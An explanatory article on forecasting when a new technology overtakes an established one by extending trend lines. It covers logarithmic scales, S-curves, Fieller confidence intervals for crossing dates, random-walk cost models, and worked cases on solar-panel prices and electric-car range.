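# Forecasting when a new method will overtake an old one by extending their trend lines

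## What the method is and what it assumes

Technological forecasting tries to predict what machines and techniques will be able to do, and by when. One of its simplest procedures compares an established method with a newer one that does the same job less well but is improving faster. The forecaster plots the past results of each method, fits a line to each set of points, and extends both lines into the future to find the date when they meet.

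Suppose that an ordinary lamp gives 100 lumens for each watt of power, and that manufacturers have been raising that by 5 percent a year. A new kind of lamp, still in the laboratory, gives only 20 lumens per watt but has been improving by 30 percent a year. The new lamp starts at a fifth of the old one's efficiency, and that ratio grows by nearly 24 percent a year. If both rates hold, the old lamp will give about 141 lumens per watt after seven years and the new one about 126. After eight years the new lamp will lead by about 163 to 148, so the trend lines cross about seven and a half years from the start.

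The ordinary lamp is the *incumbent*, the established method whose performance the laboratory lamp, the *challenger*, must match. Lumens per watt is the *metric*, which here means the measure of performance together with the test set and test conditions. A lamp in a cool laboratory and a lamp in a hot ceiling fitting are therefore on different metrics, even though the unit is the same. A *trend line* is a line or curve that a forecaster fits to one method's results, and the *crossing date* is when the extended trend lines of the incumbent and challenger meet.

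The forecaster also has to decide which results to fit. A line through all of them describes the typical lamp of each year. A *record line* runs only through the best result achieved so far, so it can stall but never fall. Comparing a record line for the challenger with an average line for the incumbent will date the crossing too early. Hetman, in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 survey for NATO's aerospace advisory group, described a related line, the envelope curve, which joins the peaks of successive techniques. For speed of travel, it runs from trains and cars through aircraft to rockets. An envelope can keep rising after each technique in it has reached its limit, which makes it attractive for long forecasts. But it treats the challenger's successes as a continuation of the same line, so dating a crossing requires a separate line for each method.

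Researchers can test such forecasts in two ways. A *live forecast* is one published before anyone knew the outcome. For a *hindcast*, a researcher forecasts from a past date using only the data available then, and checks the result against what happened. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made more than 6,000 hindcasts of the costs of 53 technologies. Hindcasts are plentiful and quick to score, but someone who reconstructs a crossing today already knows which challenger won, and therefore which one to plot, even without using the later data.

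### Logarithmic scales and the choice of axis

On ordinary graph paper, the performance of a lamp that improves by 30 percent a year follows an increasingly steep curve that is hard to extend by eye. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200. Growth at a constant percentage rate therefore becomes a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. Drawing on their consulting work, Vanston and Vanston claim in *Planning Tools for Informed Decisions* that the key technical measures of most new technologies improve at a constant percentage rate for a large part of their development. This claim is based on practitioners' experience rather than a controlled test, but it is the main practical argument for using a logarithmic scale.

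The logarithmic scale can also show very wide ranges. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt of solar-panel capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 money, and $0.82 in 2013. On an ordinary scale that included the 1956 price, the prices of recent decades would look like a flat line near zero. The price of coal rose and fell by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-run trend. Both price histories are readable on a logarithmic plot.

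Extending trend lines does not suit every metric. The percentage of correct answers cannot exceed 100, so it cannot grow at a constant rate for long. The error rate is often better to plot because it can keep halving.

The horizontal axis usually shows time, but it can also show cumulative output, research spending, or the amount of data or computing power used to train a computer system. Hetman, for example, reproduced a chart that plots the performance of turbojet engines against the number built so far, on the reasoning that makers learn by repetition. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018) observed in *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?* that plots against cumulative output and plots against time often give similar forecasts. The reason is that if cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output, and cumulative output grows by a steady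 percentage a year, then cost also falls by a steady percentage a year.

The axes give different forecasts when output, spending or computing power suddenly speeds up or stalls. A crossing on any axis except time is an amount, such as a number of engines or dollars. To convert that amount into a year, a forecaster must also predict when the world will have built or spent that much.

### Where trend extrapolation came from

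Vanston and Vanston credit the American writer Henry Adams with first noticing, in the early 1900s, that technologies tend to double in performance at regular intervals. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), modern technology forecasting arguably began in 1945 with *Toward New Horizons*, a report that a committee under Theodore von Karman wrote for the US Army Air Forces. Early forecasts relied on expert opinion. Lenz's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting* (1959), was part of the effort to replace expert opinion with stated procedures. Many companies took up forecasting during the 1960s and 1970s.

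The best-known trend line dates from 1965, when Gordon Moore, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, extended the growth in the number of components on a chip. In the version of Moore's law that people now quote, the number of transistors doubles every two years. In an interview in the early 1980s, Moore told one of the Vanstons that for years he had been nervous about basing business decisions on the law, because he knew how hard the past advances had been and doubted that the industry could keep them up.

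Hetman reported that extrapolation was the most popular method, although some called it "naive". Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, graded a set of forecasts from 1967. He found that roughly 80 percent of those about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. He attributed the difference to sustained trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. This gives some support for extending a long trend, but less for extending the short trend of a new method.

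### The S-curve

Growth at a constant percentage has to stop somewhere, and forecasters borrowed from biology a curve that does stop. The S-curve starts slowly, climbs fast in the middle and flattens onto a plateau. Among the forecasting articles that *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviewed, it was the most common growth curve. Its usual form, the logistic curve, is

Y(t) = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt))

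where Y(t) is performance at time t, L is the upper limit, a fixes where the curve sits in time and b how steeply it climbs.

Early in the curve, the term a·e^(−bt) is much larger than 1, so the formula is approximately (L/a)·e^(bt). This is exponential growth, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The limit L appears only in the ratio L/a, so curves with different limits but the same ratio have nearly the same early points, and the limit cannot be determined from those points.

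The lamp example shows how much the forecast can depend on this. Suppose the laboratory lamp follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 130 lumens per watt (a = 5.5 and b = 0.3, with time in years from today). It would have given 6.8 lumens per watt four years ago, 11.8 two years ago and 20 today. Steady growth of 30 percent gives 7.0, 11.8 and 20. Ordinary measurement error would exceed the difference. Seven years from now, steady growth gives 126 lumens per watt and the logistic curve only 78. On the logistic curve, the lamp never overtakes the incumbent, because the incumbent passes 130 during the sixth year.

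Extending a straight line ignores any ceiling, so a forecaster may predict a crossing that never happens. Fitting an S-curve can cause the opposite error. Wagenvoort (2026), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, showed that the standard fitting methods tend to place the plateau too low, so a forecaster who estimates the ceiling from early data may rule out a crossing that does happen. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argued for treating S-curves as observed regularities with no causal force. On that view, a forecaster needs a separate reason to believe in a particular ceiling, such as a known physical limit.

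### Matching the incumbent, satisfying users, taking the market

People use S-curves to show either how well a technology performs or how many people use it, and confusing the two has muddled many forecasts. *A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971) models use, with the new product's market share rising along a logistic curve while the old product's share shrinks. The two shares cross when each product has half the market, but this can happen years before or after the performance lines meet.

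The crossing date is only the date when the challenger matches the incumbent's performance on the chosen metric. When the challenger becomes good enough for users depends on what they need it for. If 80 lumens per watt is enough for a bicycle light, and the new lamp is tougher or cheaper, cyclists can switch in the sixth year, while the incumbent still leads by 129 to 80. Other buyers may hold out long after the crossing. The National Research Council observed that in markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, a better product usually cannot displace an older one immediately unless it is substantially better in several respects, including price, quality and convenience.

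*Wide adoption* depends on still more factors. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, studied ten transitions between generations of lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto chips, to explain why some new technologies win quickly and others take decades. They argue that the pace depends on whether the products and infrastructure the new technology needs are ready for it, and on how much the old technology can still gain from improvements in the products and infrastructure it uses. For example, an excellent lamp will spread slowly if it fits no existing socket. The range of plausible outcomes is very wide even for a technology with a long record. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, estimate with 90 percent probability that solar panels will supply between 18 and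 290 petawatt-hours of electricity a year in 2050.

Hetman's survey distinguished several stages that a forecast can target, including a laboratory demonstration, a full-scale prototype, first commercial use and wide adoption. When a new method's laboratory record passes the performance of products already on sale, the method has reached only the demonstration stage.

### Four assumptions

*Both trends continue.* Vanston and Vanston held that a trend lasts until the technology nears a limit or one of the forces behind the trend changes, such as demand, budgets or progress in supporting technologies. Their rule of thumb is that one can extend a trend with some confidence for about half as long as it has lasted. By that rule, the lamp forecast, which reaches seven and a half years ahead, would need fifteen years of data on both lamps, and few challengers are that old when people start asking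 about them. A trend can also cause changes that end it. Many experts in the early 1970s expected oil to reach $50 to $200 a barrel by the end of the century. Forecasters at one energy company reasoned that high prices would push users to burn less oil, projected the gains in efficiency, and arrived at $15 to $20, which the Vanstons judged quite accurate.

*Both methods are on the same metric.* The comparison fails if the tests differ, or if the metric leaves out something that users care about. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021), in *Anticipating the Next Technology*, collected data on infantry weapons from 1200 to 2018, and their figures for two early weapons show that the choice of metric can change which one is ahead. A longbow shot five arrows a minute to an effective range of 75 metres. A harquebus, an early gun, fired one shot a minute to 50 metres, but its ball was about five times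 as fast as the arrow at launch and carried about seven times the energy. The harquebus was therefore far behind the longbow in rate of fire but already ahead in energy. Kott and colleagues combined speed, range, rate of fire and projectile mass into a single figure, which is about 2.4 times as high for the harquebus as for the longbow. But they chose the weights so that the figure would follow a smooth trend over the centuries, so it may not reflect what a commander of archers would have wanted.

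*The forecaster has picked the right challenger.* The challenger on the chart may stall while one that nobody plotted overtakes the incumbent. As the Vanstons pointed out, a forecaster can use the trend for a whole function to estimate when a level of performance will arrive, but not which technology will deliver it. Picking the steepest line among many candidates also tends to overstate the challenger's future progress. If twenty laboratories are working on twenty lamps, the lamp that has improved fastest recently probably owes part of that improvement to luck.

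*The two develop independently.* Farmer and Lafond made this assumption explicitly when they compared solar panels with a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much and was not getting cheaper. They expected the costs to cross after about eleven years. The assumption is reasonable for a rival like coal, but it fails when the makers of the incumbent respond to the threat or when both methods draw on the same advances. Better electronics, for example, might improve both lamps and leave the gap between them unchanged. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) objects more broadly that technologies interact in many ways besides competition. Kott and colleagues cite earlier work that explains exponential trends partly by competitors reacting to one another. If that explanation is right, the incumbent's past slope already reflects the rivals it had at the time, and a stronger challenger could make that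 slope steeper.

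## How to calculate a crossing date and its uncertainty

### Where two trend lines meet

A straight trend line on a logarithmic scale has the form y = a + b·t. Here y is the natural logarithm (ln) of performance, t is the number of years from today, a is the height of the line today and b is its slope. With I for the incumbent and C for the challenger, the lines meet at the date t* that satisfies

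a_I + b_I·t* = a_C + b_C·t*

Solving for t* gives

t* = (a_I − a_C) / (b_C − b_I)

The numerator is how far the challenger trails today, and the denominator is how much of that gap it closes each year. In the lamp example, the gap is ln 100 − ln 20 = 1.609. The slopes are ln 1.05 = 0.049 for the ordinary lamp and ln 1.30 = 0.262 for the new one, so the gap closes by 0.214 a year, which gives the same 7.5 years as before. The formula also works for costs, where lower is better, because both differences change sign. If the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of computing power instead of time, the formula gives the logarithm of the computing power at which the lines cross.

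A forecaster has only estimates of these four numbers. An error in today's gap shifts the crossing date relatively little. If the new lamp is really 10 percent more efficient than the laboratory reported, the crossing comes about five months sooner. An error in a slope is worse because its effect grows every year until the lines meet. If the closing rate of 0.214 is wrong by up to 0.02 in either direction, the crossing falls between 6.9 and 8.3 years from now, which is still a useful forecast. When the two slopes are close, the same error changes the date much more, however carefully the forecaster has measured today's performance. If the new lamp were improving by only 10 percent a year, the closing rate would be 0.047 and the central date 34.6 years away. An error of 0.02 could then put the crossing anywhere from 24 to 61 years away, and an error of 0.05 could mean that the lines never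 meet.

### Fieller's method

Suppose the forecaster has five yearly results for each lamp, the latest from today, and that results typically lie about 10 percent off the fitted lines. The gap between the fitted lines on any date then has a standard error, the typical amount the gap would change if the laboratories repeated all their measurements. The standard error is smallest in the middle of the data and grows for dates further from it, because a small error in slope tilts the whole line.

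Edgar Fieller devised a way to put confidence limits on a ratio of two estimates, and in 1959 Marvin Kastenbaum applied it to the crossing of two fitted lines. For each candidate date, the forecaster compares the size of the gap between the fitted lines with the gap's standard error times a multiplier. If the gap is larger, it differs significantly from zero and the date is excluded. Otherwise, the lines could plausibly meet then, and the date stays in the confidence set. With ten results and four fitted numbers, the multiplier for 95 percent confidence is 2.45.

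For the lamps, the fitted gap three years from now is 4.2 times its standard error, so the forecaster can rule out that date. At five years the gap is only 1.7 times its standard error, so the forecaster can't rule that date out. At fifteen years the new lamp is ahead on the fitted lines, but by only 2.1 standard errors, so that date can't be ruled out either. At twenty years its lead is 2.7 standard errors, which is enough to rule out that date. The dates that remain run from 4.3 to 17.6 years from now.

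There is no need to test every date separately. Lye and Hirschberg, in *Ratios of Parameters*, give the limits of a Fieller interval as the two solutions of a quadratic equation. Writing A for today's gap, D for the closing rate, v_A and v_D for their variances (squared standard errors), v_AD for their covariance and q for the multiplier, the equation for a crossing date is

(D² − q²·v_D)·t² − 2(A·D − q²·v_AD)·t + (A² − q²·v_A) = 0

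The central estimate of 7.5 years is much nearer the early end of the interval than the late end because the calculation divides by the uncertain closing rate. The lamp data are compatible with closing rates from about 0.10 to 0.32 a year, a symmetrical range around 0.214. Dividing today's gap by 0.32 gives 5 years, and dividing it by 0.10 gives more than 15. GraphPad's *Why is the 95% confidence interval of the X intercept* explains the same asymmetry for a single line crossing zero, and notes that it is most visible with a few widely scattered points. Most data on new technologies are similarly few and scattered.

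Much statistical software uses a shortcut called the delta method, which assumes that the ratio changes linearly with small errors. It always gives a symmetrical interval, in this case from 2.6 to 12.5 years, so it includes dates that the data rule out and omits five years of late dates that are consistent with the data. Lye and Hirschberg report that Fieller intervals contain the true value at a rate closer to the stated confidence level.

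If the scatter is 20 percent instead of 10, the fitted lines and the central date stay the same, but the closing rate of 0.214 is only 2.39 times its standard error. That is below the multiplier, so the slopes no longer differ significantly. The confidence set now contains every date from 2.6 years from now onward, as well as every date more than about 387 years ago. It includes both ranges because the data can no longer rule out that the lines are parallel and never meet, or that they are slowly moving apart and met in the distant past. In the quadratic equation, the coefficient D² − q²·v_D has become negative. With even noisier data, the set can include every date.

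An endless interval is a legitimate result, and it means the forecaster cannot rule out that the challenger never catches up. Lumley (2009), in *confidence interval or error of x intercept of a linear regression*, warned that the delta method is very bad for such ratios unless the denominator is well away from zero, and that near zero "nothing really works". He accepted Fieller's method as valid, but only in a weaker sense than a user might like. Its 95 percent intervals include the true date in 95 percent of uses partly because some of them include almost every date.

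The calculation is easy to run. Lee's *FiellerC* provides a function for the statistics language R that computes Fieller limits for the crossing of two regression lines. Its demonstration gives limits of −0.53 and −0.39 for a crossing whose true position is −0.5, but it uses 1,000 simulated data points, and technology forecasters seldom have even twenty.

### Two or three results for the challenger

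Fitting a line means estimating two numbers from the data, its height and its slope. The multiplier for a fitted line therefore depends on the number of points minus two, called the degrees of freedom, according to notes from Michigan Tech. With only two points, there are zero degrees of freedom. The line passes exactly through both points, so the scatter can't be estimated. A forecaster can still calculate a crossing date from two points, but any error bar on it must come from an assumption.

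With three points, there is one degree of freedom and the 95 percent multiplier is 12.7, compared with 4.3 for four points and 2.3 for ten. Suppose the new lamp has three yearly results with the same 10 percent scatter as before. Its slope is then 0.26 plus or minus 0.90, a range from losing nearly half its efficiency each year to more than tripling it. Even if the forecaster knew the ordinary lamp's trend exactly, the scatter of those three results would have to be below about 2.4 percent for the new lamp's improvement to be significantly faster.

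One way round this is to assume that both technologies have the same scatter and estimate it from all the results together. Three results for the challenger and five for the incumbent leave four degrees of freedom, and the multiplier falls to 2.8. But there is evidence against that assumption. Farmer and Lafond compared each technology's *drift*, the average yearly change in the logarithm of its cost, with its *volatility*, the typical size of the yearly departures from that average. Faster-improving technologies were also more volatile. The fitted relation was

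volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

and it accounted for 87 percent of the variation between technologies. If the relation carried over from costs to lamp efficiency, the new lamp would be nearly four times as volatile as the ordinary one. Borrowing the incumbent's scatter would then make the crossing date look far more certain than it is. The relation does at least offer a rough volatility for a challenger with only two results, since two results are enough to estimate a drift.

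### A random walk with drift

Forecasting from a fitted line assumes that every departure from the trend is temporary. If this year's lamp is 10 percent better than the line, the forecast for next year is back on the line. This is implausible for many technologies, because a cheaper production process is still available the next year and later improvements start from the new level.

Farmer and Lafond therefore modelled the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

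y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each year the log cost changes by the drift μ, which is negative for an improving technology, plus a random shock n_t whose standard deviation is the volatility K. These shocks accumulate instead of fading. The forecast starts from the latest observed cost rather than the fitted line, and its log cost changes each year by the average of the last m yearly changes. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the period, because the costs in between cancel out.

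The size of the error follows from the model in a few steps. Over a horizon of τ years, τ new shocks arrive, each with variance K², and together they contribute τK². The estimated drift is also wrong. As an average of m changes it has variance K²/m, and because the forecast multiplies it by τ, its error contributes τ²K²/m. The expected squared error is therefore

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

When the horizon equals the number of past changes, future shocks and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally to the forecast error, and at longer horizons uncertainty about the drift contributes more. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 13 with 33 past changes and 30 with only five. The forecaster must also estimate the volatility K from the same short record. Dividing the forecast error by this estimate instead of the true volatility multiplies the expected square of the normalized error by (m − 1)/(m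 − 3), which is 2 when m is five.

### How the hindcasts turned out

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made hindcasts from every past year for which they had six years of costs. They estimated drift and volatility from the five latest changes and forecast every later year on record, up to twenty years ahead. Their technologies ranged from transistors, whose cost had a drift of −0.50 a year, to Japanese beer, at −0.03. They divided each error by the estimated volatility so that they could pool the errors and compare them with a single prediction.

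The squared errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but they were about twice as large as the simple random walk implied. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next. The yearly change became μ + v_t + θ·v_(t−1), where v_t is the new shock and θ, the autocorrelation parameter, is the fraction of the previous year's shock that carries over. Setting θ to 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every horizon. Because the hindcasts overlap and are not independent, Farmer and Lafond checked the match by simulation. They generated artificial cost histories from the model and repeated the whole exercise on them. The real errors looked like the simulated ones when θ was 0.63, but clearly did not when θ was zero.

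A single value of θ fits all twenty horizons, which is good evidence for the shape of the formula. The value itself is harder to interpret, because when Farmer and Lafond estimated θ separately for each technology, the average was only about 0.25. The higher value probably makes up for other things the model leaves out, such as drifts that change over time, and they acknowledged that their records were too short to show whether the model was correctly specified. Longer histories did improve the forecasts, with errors falling steadily as they raised m from 4 to 16. Beyond eleven years, progress tended to be slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

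The choice of technologies matters more when predicting a crossing. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped the 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose at a log rate of 0.13 a year. Someone looking for a challenger to coal around 1960 could easily have picked nuclear power, and could not have known it would fail this filter. The hindcasts therefore measure how predictable costs are among technologies that did improve. Researchers have since run other large tests, but the solar forecast uses the error formula from this one.

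### The chance that solar panels undercut a rival

If the costs of two technologies move independently, the gap between their log costs also follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Write S for solar panels and R for a rival. The probability that solar is cheaper after τ years is

P = ½·[1 + erf(M / (√2·σ))]

where erf is the error function, a standard function for areas under the bell curve. M is the central forecast of the gap, and σ is its standard deviation:

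M = (y_R − y_S) + τ·(μ_R − μ_S)

σ² = (K_S² + K_R²)·A / (1 + θ²)

A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)·(τ + τ²/m)

With θ = 0, the last expression reduces to τ + τ²/m.

Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 for solar panels from 33 yearly changes. They compared solar with a rival that had no price trend and cost a third of solar's 2013 price, so the gap in log price was ln 3, or 1.099. At 0.10 a year, the gap closes in about 11 years, so the central lines cross in 2024. In this model, M is zero on that date, and P, the probability that solar is cheaper, is one half whatever the volatility.

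If the forecaster doubts that the trend will continue, the date when solar has a 50 percent chance of being ahead is later than the date when the lines cross. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that solar prices will stop falling before they reach a third of their 2013 level. For the overall probability to be 50 percent, solar must have about a 71 percent chance of being ahead if the trend continues. It reaches that chance around 2030, six years after the lines cross.

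The table gives the probability that solar is cheaper than its rival in a given year. It compares results based on the 33 yearly changes that Farmer and Lafond used with results based on only five changes that have the same drift and volatility. The calculation holds the rival's price fixed for simplicity and treats solar's volatility as known.

| Year | 33 yearly changes | 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
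| 2018 | 10% | 16% |
| 2024 | 50% | 50% |
| 2030 | 72% | 64% |
| 2040 | 87% | 73% |
| 2045 | 90% | 76% |

A buyer who wants to be 90 percent sure that solar will be cheaper has to wait until about 2045, two decades after the central date. With only five yearly changes in the record, the probability never reaches 90 percent. It levels off at about 87 percent, because so short a record leaves roughly a 13 percent chance that the true drift is zero or upward. At long horizons, the probability depends only on how many standard errors separate the two slopes, which also determines whether the Fieller interval has an end.

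The range for the price forecast also widens when it is based on fewer changes. The central forecast for 2024 is $0.27 a watt in 2013 dollars. The 95 percent range runs from about $0.06 to $1.24 with 33 changes and from $0.03 to $2.65 with five. The second range would be wider still if the forecaster allowed for the error in estimating volatility from only five changes.

### What solar panels have cost since

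Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) reproduces a series of yearly prices for solar modules, which are the panels without installation. In 2021 dollars, the price fell from $0.734 a watt in 2013 to $0.267 in 2021. A third of the 2013 price is $0.245, so solar had almost reached the rival's price by 2021. Farmer and Lafond started from a higher 2013 price, about $0.95 in 2021 dollars. A third of that is about $0.32, and the series' 2021 price was already below that. The starting prices differ at least partly because the series changes source. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) takes Farmer and Lafond's figures for 2004 to 2009 and benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe from 2010 onward.

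By November 2023, solar was undoubtedly cheaper on either basis. pv magazine's *China module prices hit record lows, operating rates estimated around 60%* (2023) put the benchmark price of a standard Chinese export module at $0.13. Solar therefore passed the hypothetical rival between 2020 and 2023, one to four years before the central date. This is a good result for such a simple method, but the test was not demanding. The model gave solar a 10 percent chance of being cheaper in 2018 and a 90 percent chance only by 2045, so almost any plausible outcome would have agreed with it.

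A forecaster with only a short record in 2013 would have done much worse. In the Gapminder series, the five yearly changes up to 2013 had an average drift of −0.35 because prices had just collapsed. That drift puts the crossing in 2016, when the actual price was still 79 percent of its 2013 level. Even after allowing for the poor estimate of volatility, the formula would have given a chance of more than 90 percent that the price would be below a third of its 2013 level by 2021, when it was actually at 36 percent. All 33 changes from 1980 to 2013 give a drift of −0.114 and a crossing in late 2022. In practice, then, a short record moves the central date, here by more than six years, as well as widening the spread. The table shows only a wider spread around 2024 because both columns assume the same drift.

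Part of the later fall in price had little to do with better technology. Module prices halved in 2023 and fell by another quarter in 2024, while factories could make more than twice as many panels as the world was installing (CSIS, *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*). Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, found that Chinese companies often sold modules close to or below the cost of making them. The export price in November 2025 was $0.088 (pv magazine, *China's TOPCon solar cell prices extend four-week slide as rebate concerns ease*, 2025), or roughly $0.065 in 2013 money. That is about a quarter of the model's central forecast for 2025, but still within its 95 percent range, which extended down to about $0.05.

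Module prices also cover only part of the cost of solar power. Dardour and colleagues found that modules and inverters, the devices that convert a panel's output for the grid, made up on average only 35 percent of the installed cost of solar plants in the markets they assessed for 2025. That year, European module prices hit record lows, while the worldwide average cost of electricity from new large solar plants rose by 1 percent, to $44 per megawatt-hour. Farmer and Lafond compared modules with an invented rival because they lacked consistent data on the other costs of a solar plant.

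### Ahead on a given date, or ahead for the first time

pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) reported that the export price rebounded to $0.115 in January 2026. Chinese makers were about to lose a tax rebate on exports, and solar cells had become more expensive. In late July the price was still $0.109, according to *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). A rival selling at a steady $0.10 would have been more expensive than solar in November 2025 and cheaper again two months later.

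The probabilities in the table are for being ahead in a particular year. The chance that the challenger has been ahead at least once by then is higher, because it includes leads that the challenger has since lost. For a random walk that a forecaster can observe continuously, there is a standard formula. Let g be the starting gap, r the rate at which it closes, K the volatility and Φ(x) the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. The probability of a first lead within τ years is

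Φ((r·τ − g) / (K·√τ)) + e^(2rg/K²)·Φ(−(r·τ + g) / (K·√τ))

The first term is the probability that the new method is ahead at the end of the period, and the second is the probability that it was ahead earlier but fell back.

For the solar example, g is 1.099 and r is 0.10. The autocorrelation raises the effective long-run volatility from 0.15 to 0.207. If the forecaster also treats the drift as known, solar has a 50 percent chance of becoming cheaper for the first time within 9.2 years, in 2022, almost two years before the central lines meet. By the central date in 2024, there is about a 61 percent chance that solar has been cheaper at some point, but a 50 percent chance that it is cheaper on that date. Yearly average prices would hide the shortest periods when solar is cheaper and bring the two probabilities closer together.

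A new method's first lead is often temporary. In the same model, after solar first undercuts the rival, it has a 64 percent chance of later becoming at least 10 percent more expensive than the rival again. A record line, which tracks the lowest price to date, cannot show such a reversal. In January 2026, a record line for export prices would have been at or below $0.088, so the chart would still have shown solar as cheaper than the $0.10 rival while buyers were paying $0.115 for solar.

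## Electric cars and hard disks: two published forecasts from industry

### Christensen's electric-car chart

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), a book on why successful companies lose markets to newcomers, the Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen forecast when electric cars would become good enough for mainstream drivers. His chart compared the electric car's trend line with a line for what those drivers required. He left out the petrol car's performance because he thought it was the wrong comparison, though he accepted that electric cars might never match it.

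The idea came from his research on hard disks. By 1988, the average 3.5-inch disk could hold as much as buyers of ordinary desktop computers needed. The average 5.25-inch disk held nearly four times as much, but computer makers switched to the smaller disk, paying about 20 percent more per megabyte, because they had enough capacity and wanted smaller machines. The 3.5-inch disk's share of the desktop market rose from under 1 percent in 1985 to 60 percent in 1989. A forecaster waiting for it to match the larger disk's capacity would have missed the change.

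Horn (2025), in *From ‘get a horse’ to ‘get a car’*, quotes Christensen's figures for cars. Drivers required a range of at least 125 to 150 miles and acceleration from 0 to 60 mph in under 10 seconds. Most electric cars could travel only 50 to 80 miles on a charge and took nearly 20 seconds to reach 60 mph. Their performance was improving by 2 to 4 percent a year, while commuting distances were growing by less than 1 percent a year. In an endnote, Christensen wrote that if present rates continued, electric cars would meet drivers' requirements for range in 2015 and for acceleration in 2020. He added that engineers might run into barriers they could not overcome.

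Those inputs allow a much wider spread of dates. A car with a range of 80 miles in 1997 that improved by 4 percent a year would reach 125 miles in 2008. One that started at 50 miles and improved by 2 percent a year would not reach 150 miles until 2052, even if drivers' needs stayed the same. Christensen's date of 2015 corresponds to a starting range of 80 miles, growth of 2.5 percent a year and the lower requirement of 125 miles.

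### When typical cars reached 125 miles

Green Car Reports, a car news site, later redid Christensen's forecast with data on 50 electric cars from 1975 to 2015. Range had grown by roughly 2.5 percent a year, so his slope seemed about right, but his line was about 25 miles too high. On the new line, most electric cars would not offer 125 miles of range until around 2030.

An error of 25 miles in the starting range can account for the entire 15-year difference between the two forecasts, because range growing at 2.5 percent a year takes 15 years to go from 55 miles to 80. A 10 percent error in the starting point moves this crossing by almost four years, compared with only five months for the lamp crossing.

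For a while, new data supported the later date. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fact #938* (2016) put the median range, the middle value among the models on sale, at 73 miles for model year 2011 and 83.5 miles for 2016. At that growth rate, 2.7 percent a year, the median would reach 125 miles in about 2031. But it jumped to 114 miles in 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *FOTW #1008, December 18, 2017* (2017), and Krivevski (2019) reported that it reached 125 miles in model year 2018.

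The crossing therefore came three years after Christensen's date and twelve years before the refit's date, although the refit used more data. Christensen's date was closer partly by luck. He started his line too high, but range later grew faster than his date implied, and the errors offset each other.

Green Car Reports had pointed to the likely reason for the jump. Tesla planned a 200-mile car for 2017, General Motors was rumoured to be planning another, and Nissan was considering a battery that would give its Leaf a range of up to 150 miles. Green Car Reports warned that such cars would make its graph outdated. For a forecast two or three years ahead, the carmakers' plans were better evidence than data on the previous forty years of cars.

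The date also depends on how one counts cars. The Department of Energy's early figures list each model once and leave out versions with smaller batteries. *Median EPA Range Of New EVs In The U.S. Hits A Record* (Kane, 2024) explains that the later median counts each battery and powertrain version separately. *Typical EV Range Has More Than Tripled In 10 Years* (Loveday, 2025) describes a later chart from the department, on which the median for 2016 is 218 miles instead of 83.5. Tesla's long-range cars probably count several times in that figure. The chart's 2014 median is only 84 miles, so by this measure the typical car passed 125 miles in 2015 or 2016, very close to Christensen's date.

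| Forecast or measure | Year of reaching 125 miles |
|---|---|
| Christensen's projection | 2015 |
| Refit to 50 cars | about 2030 |
| Median, each model counted once | 2018 |
| Median, each version counted | 2015 or 2016 |
| Longest-range car on sale | 2008 at the latest |

Christensen also got the order of the two crossings wrong. He expected acceleration to become good enough five years after range. By the time of the refit, many electric cars could already reach 60 mph in under 10 seconds, and range was the main remaining weakness.

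### Typical cars and the record line

The last row of the table is for the Tesla Roadster, which had a range of 245 miles in 2008. Mitra, an engineer at Ford, judges that Christensen's prediction came true in 2012, when Tesla launched the Model S with a range of 265 miles. That judgment relies on the record line. Green Car Reports was more cautious about the same cars because they cost perhaps two or three times the average new-vehicle price of about $31,000.

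A trend line through record ranges shows what engineers can build when money is no great obstacle, but it is less useful for predicting when an ordinary car will reach the same range. From the Roadster to the Lucid Air of 2022, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *FOTW #1375, December 30, 2024* (2024) lists at 520 miles, the record grew by about 5.5 percent a year. It then stopped growing, and according to InsideEVs, the longest-range electric car of 2026 in the United States is rated at 512 miles. The median, however, rose from 257 miles in model year 2022 to 283 miles in 2024. A forecaster who assumed that typical range stays a fixed distance behind the record would have been wrong both before and after 2022.

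The median has its own weakness, because it is based on the models on offer and not on the number of cars sold. The department listed only three models in 2011, so the median of 73 miles was the range of the Nissan Leaf. A single new model could have changed it considerably.

If Christensen had used the range of petrol cars as his line, electric cars would not have crossed it yet. The U.S. Department of Energy's *FOTW #1221, January 17, 2022* (2022) gives a median range of 234 miles for electric cars in model year 2021 and 403 miles for petrol cars. The typical electric car had 42 percent less range than the typical petrol car, though far more than Christensen thought drivers needed. If electric range kept growing at its 2022–2024 pace and petrol range stayed the same, the lines would meet in about 2031.

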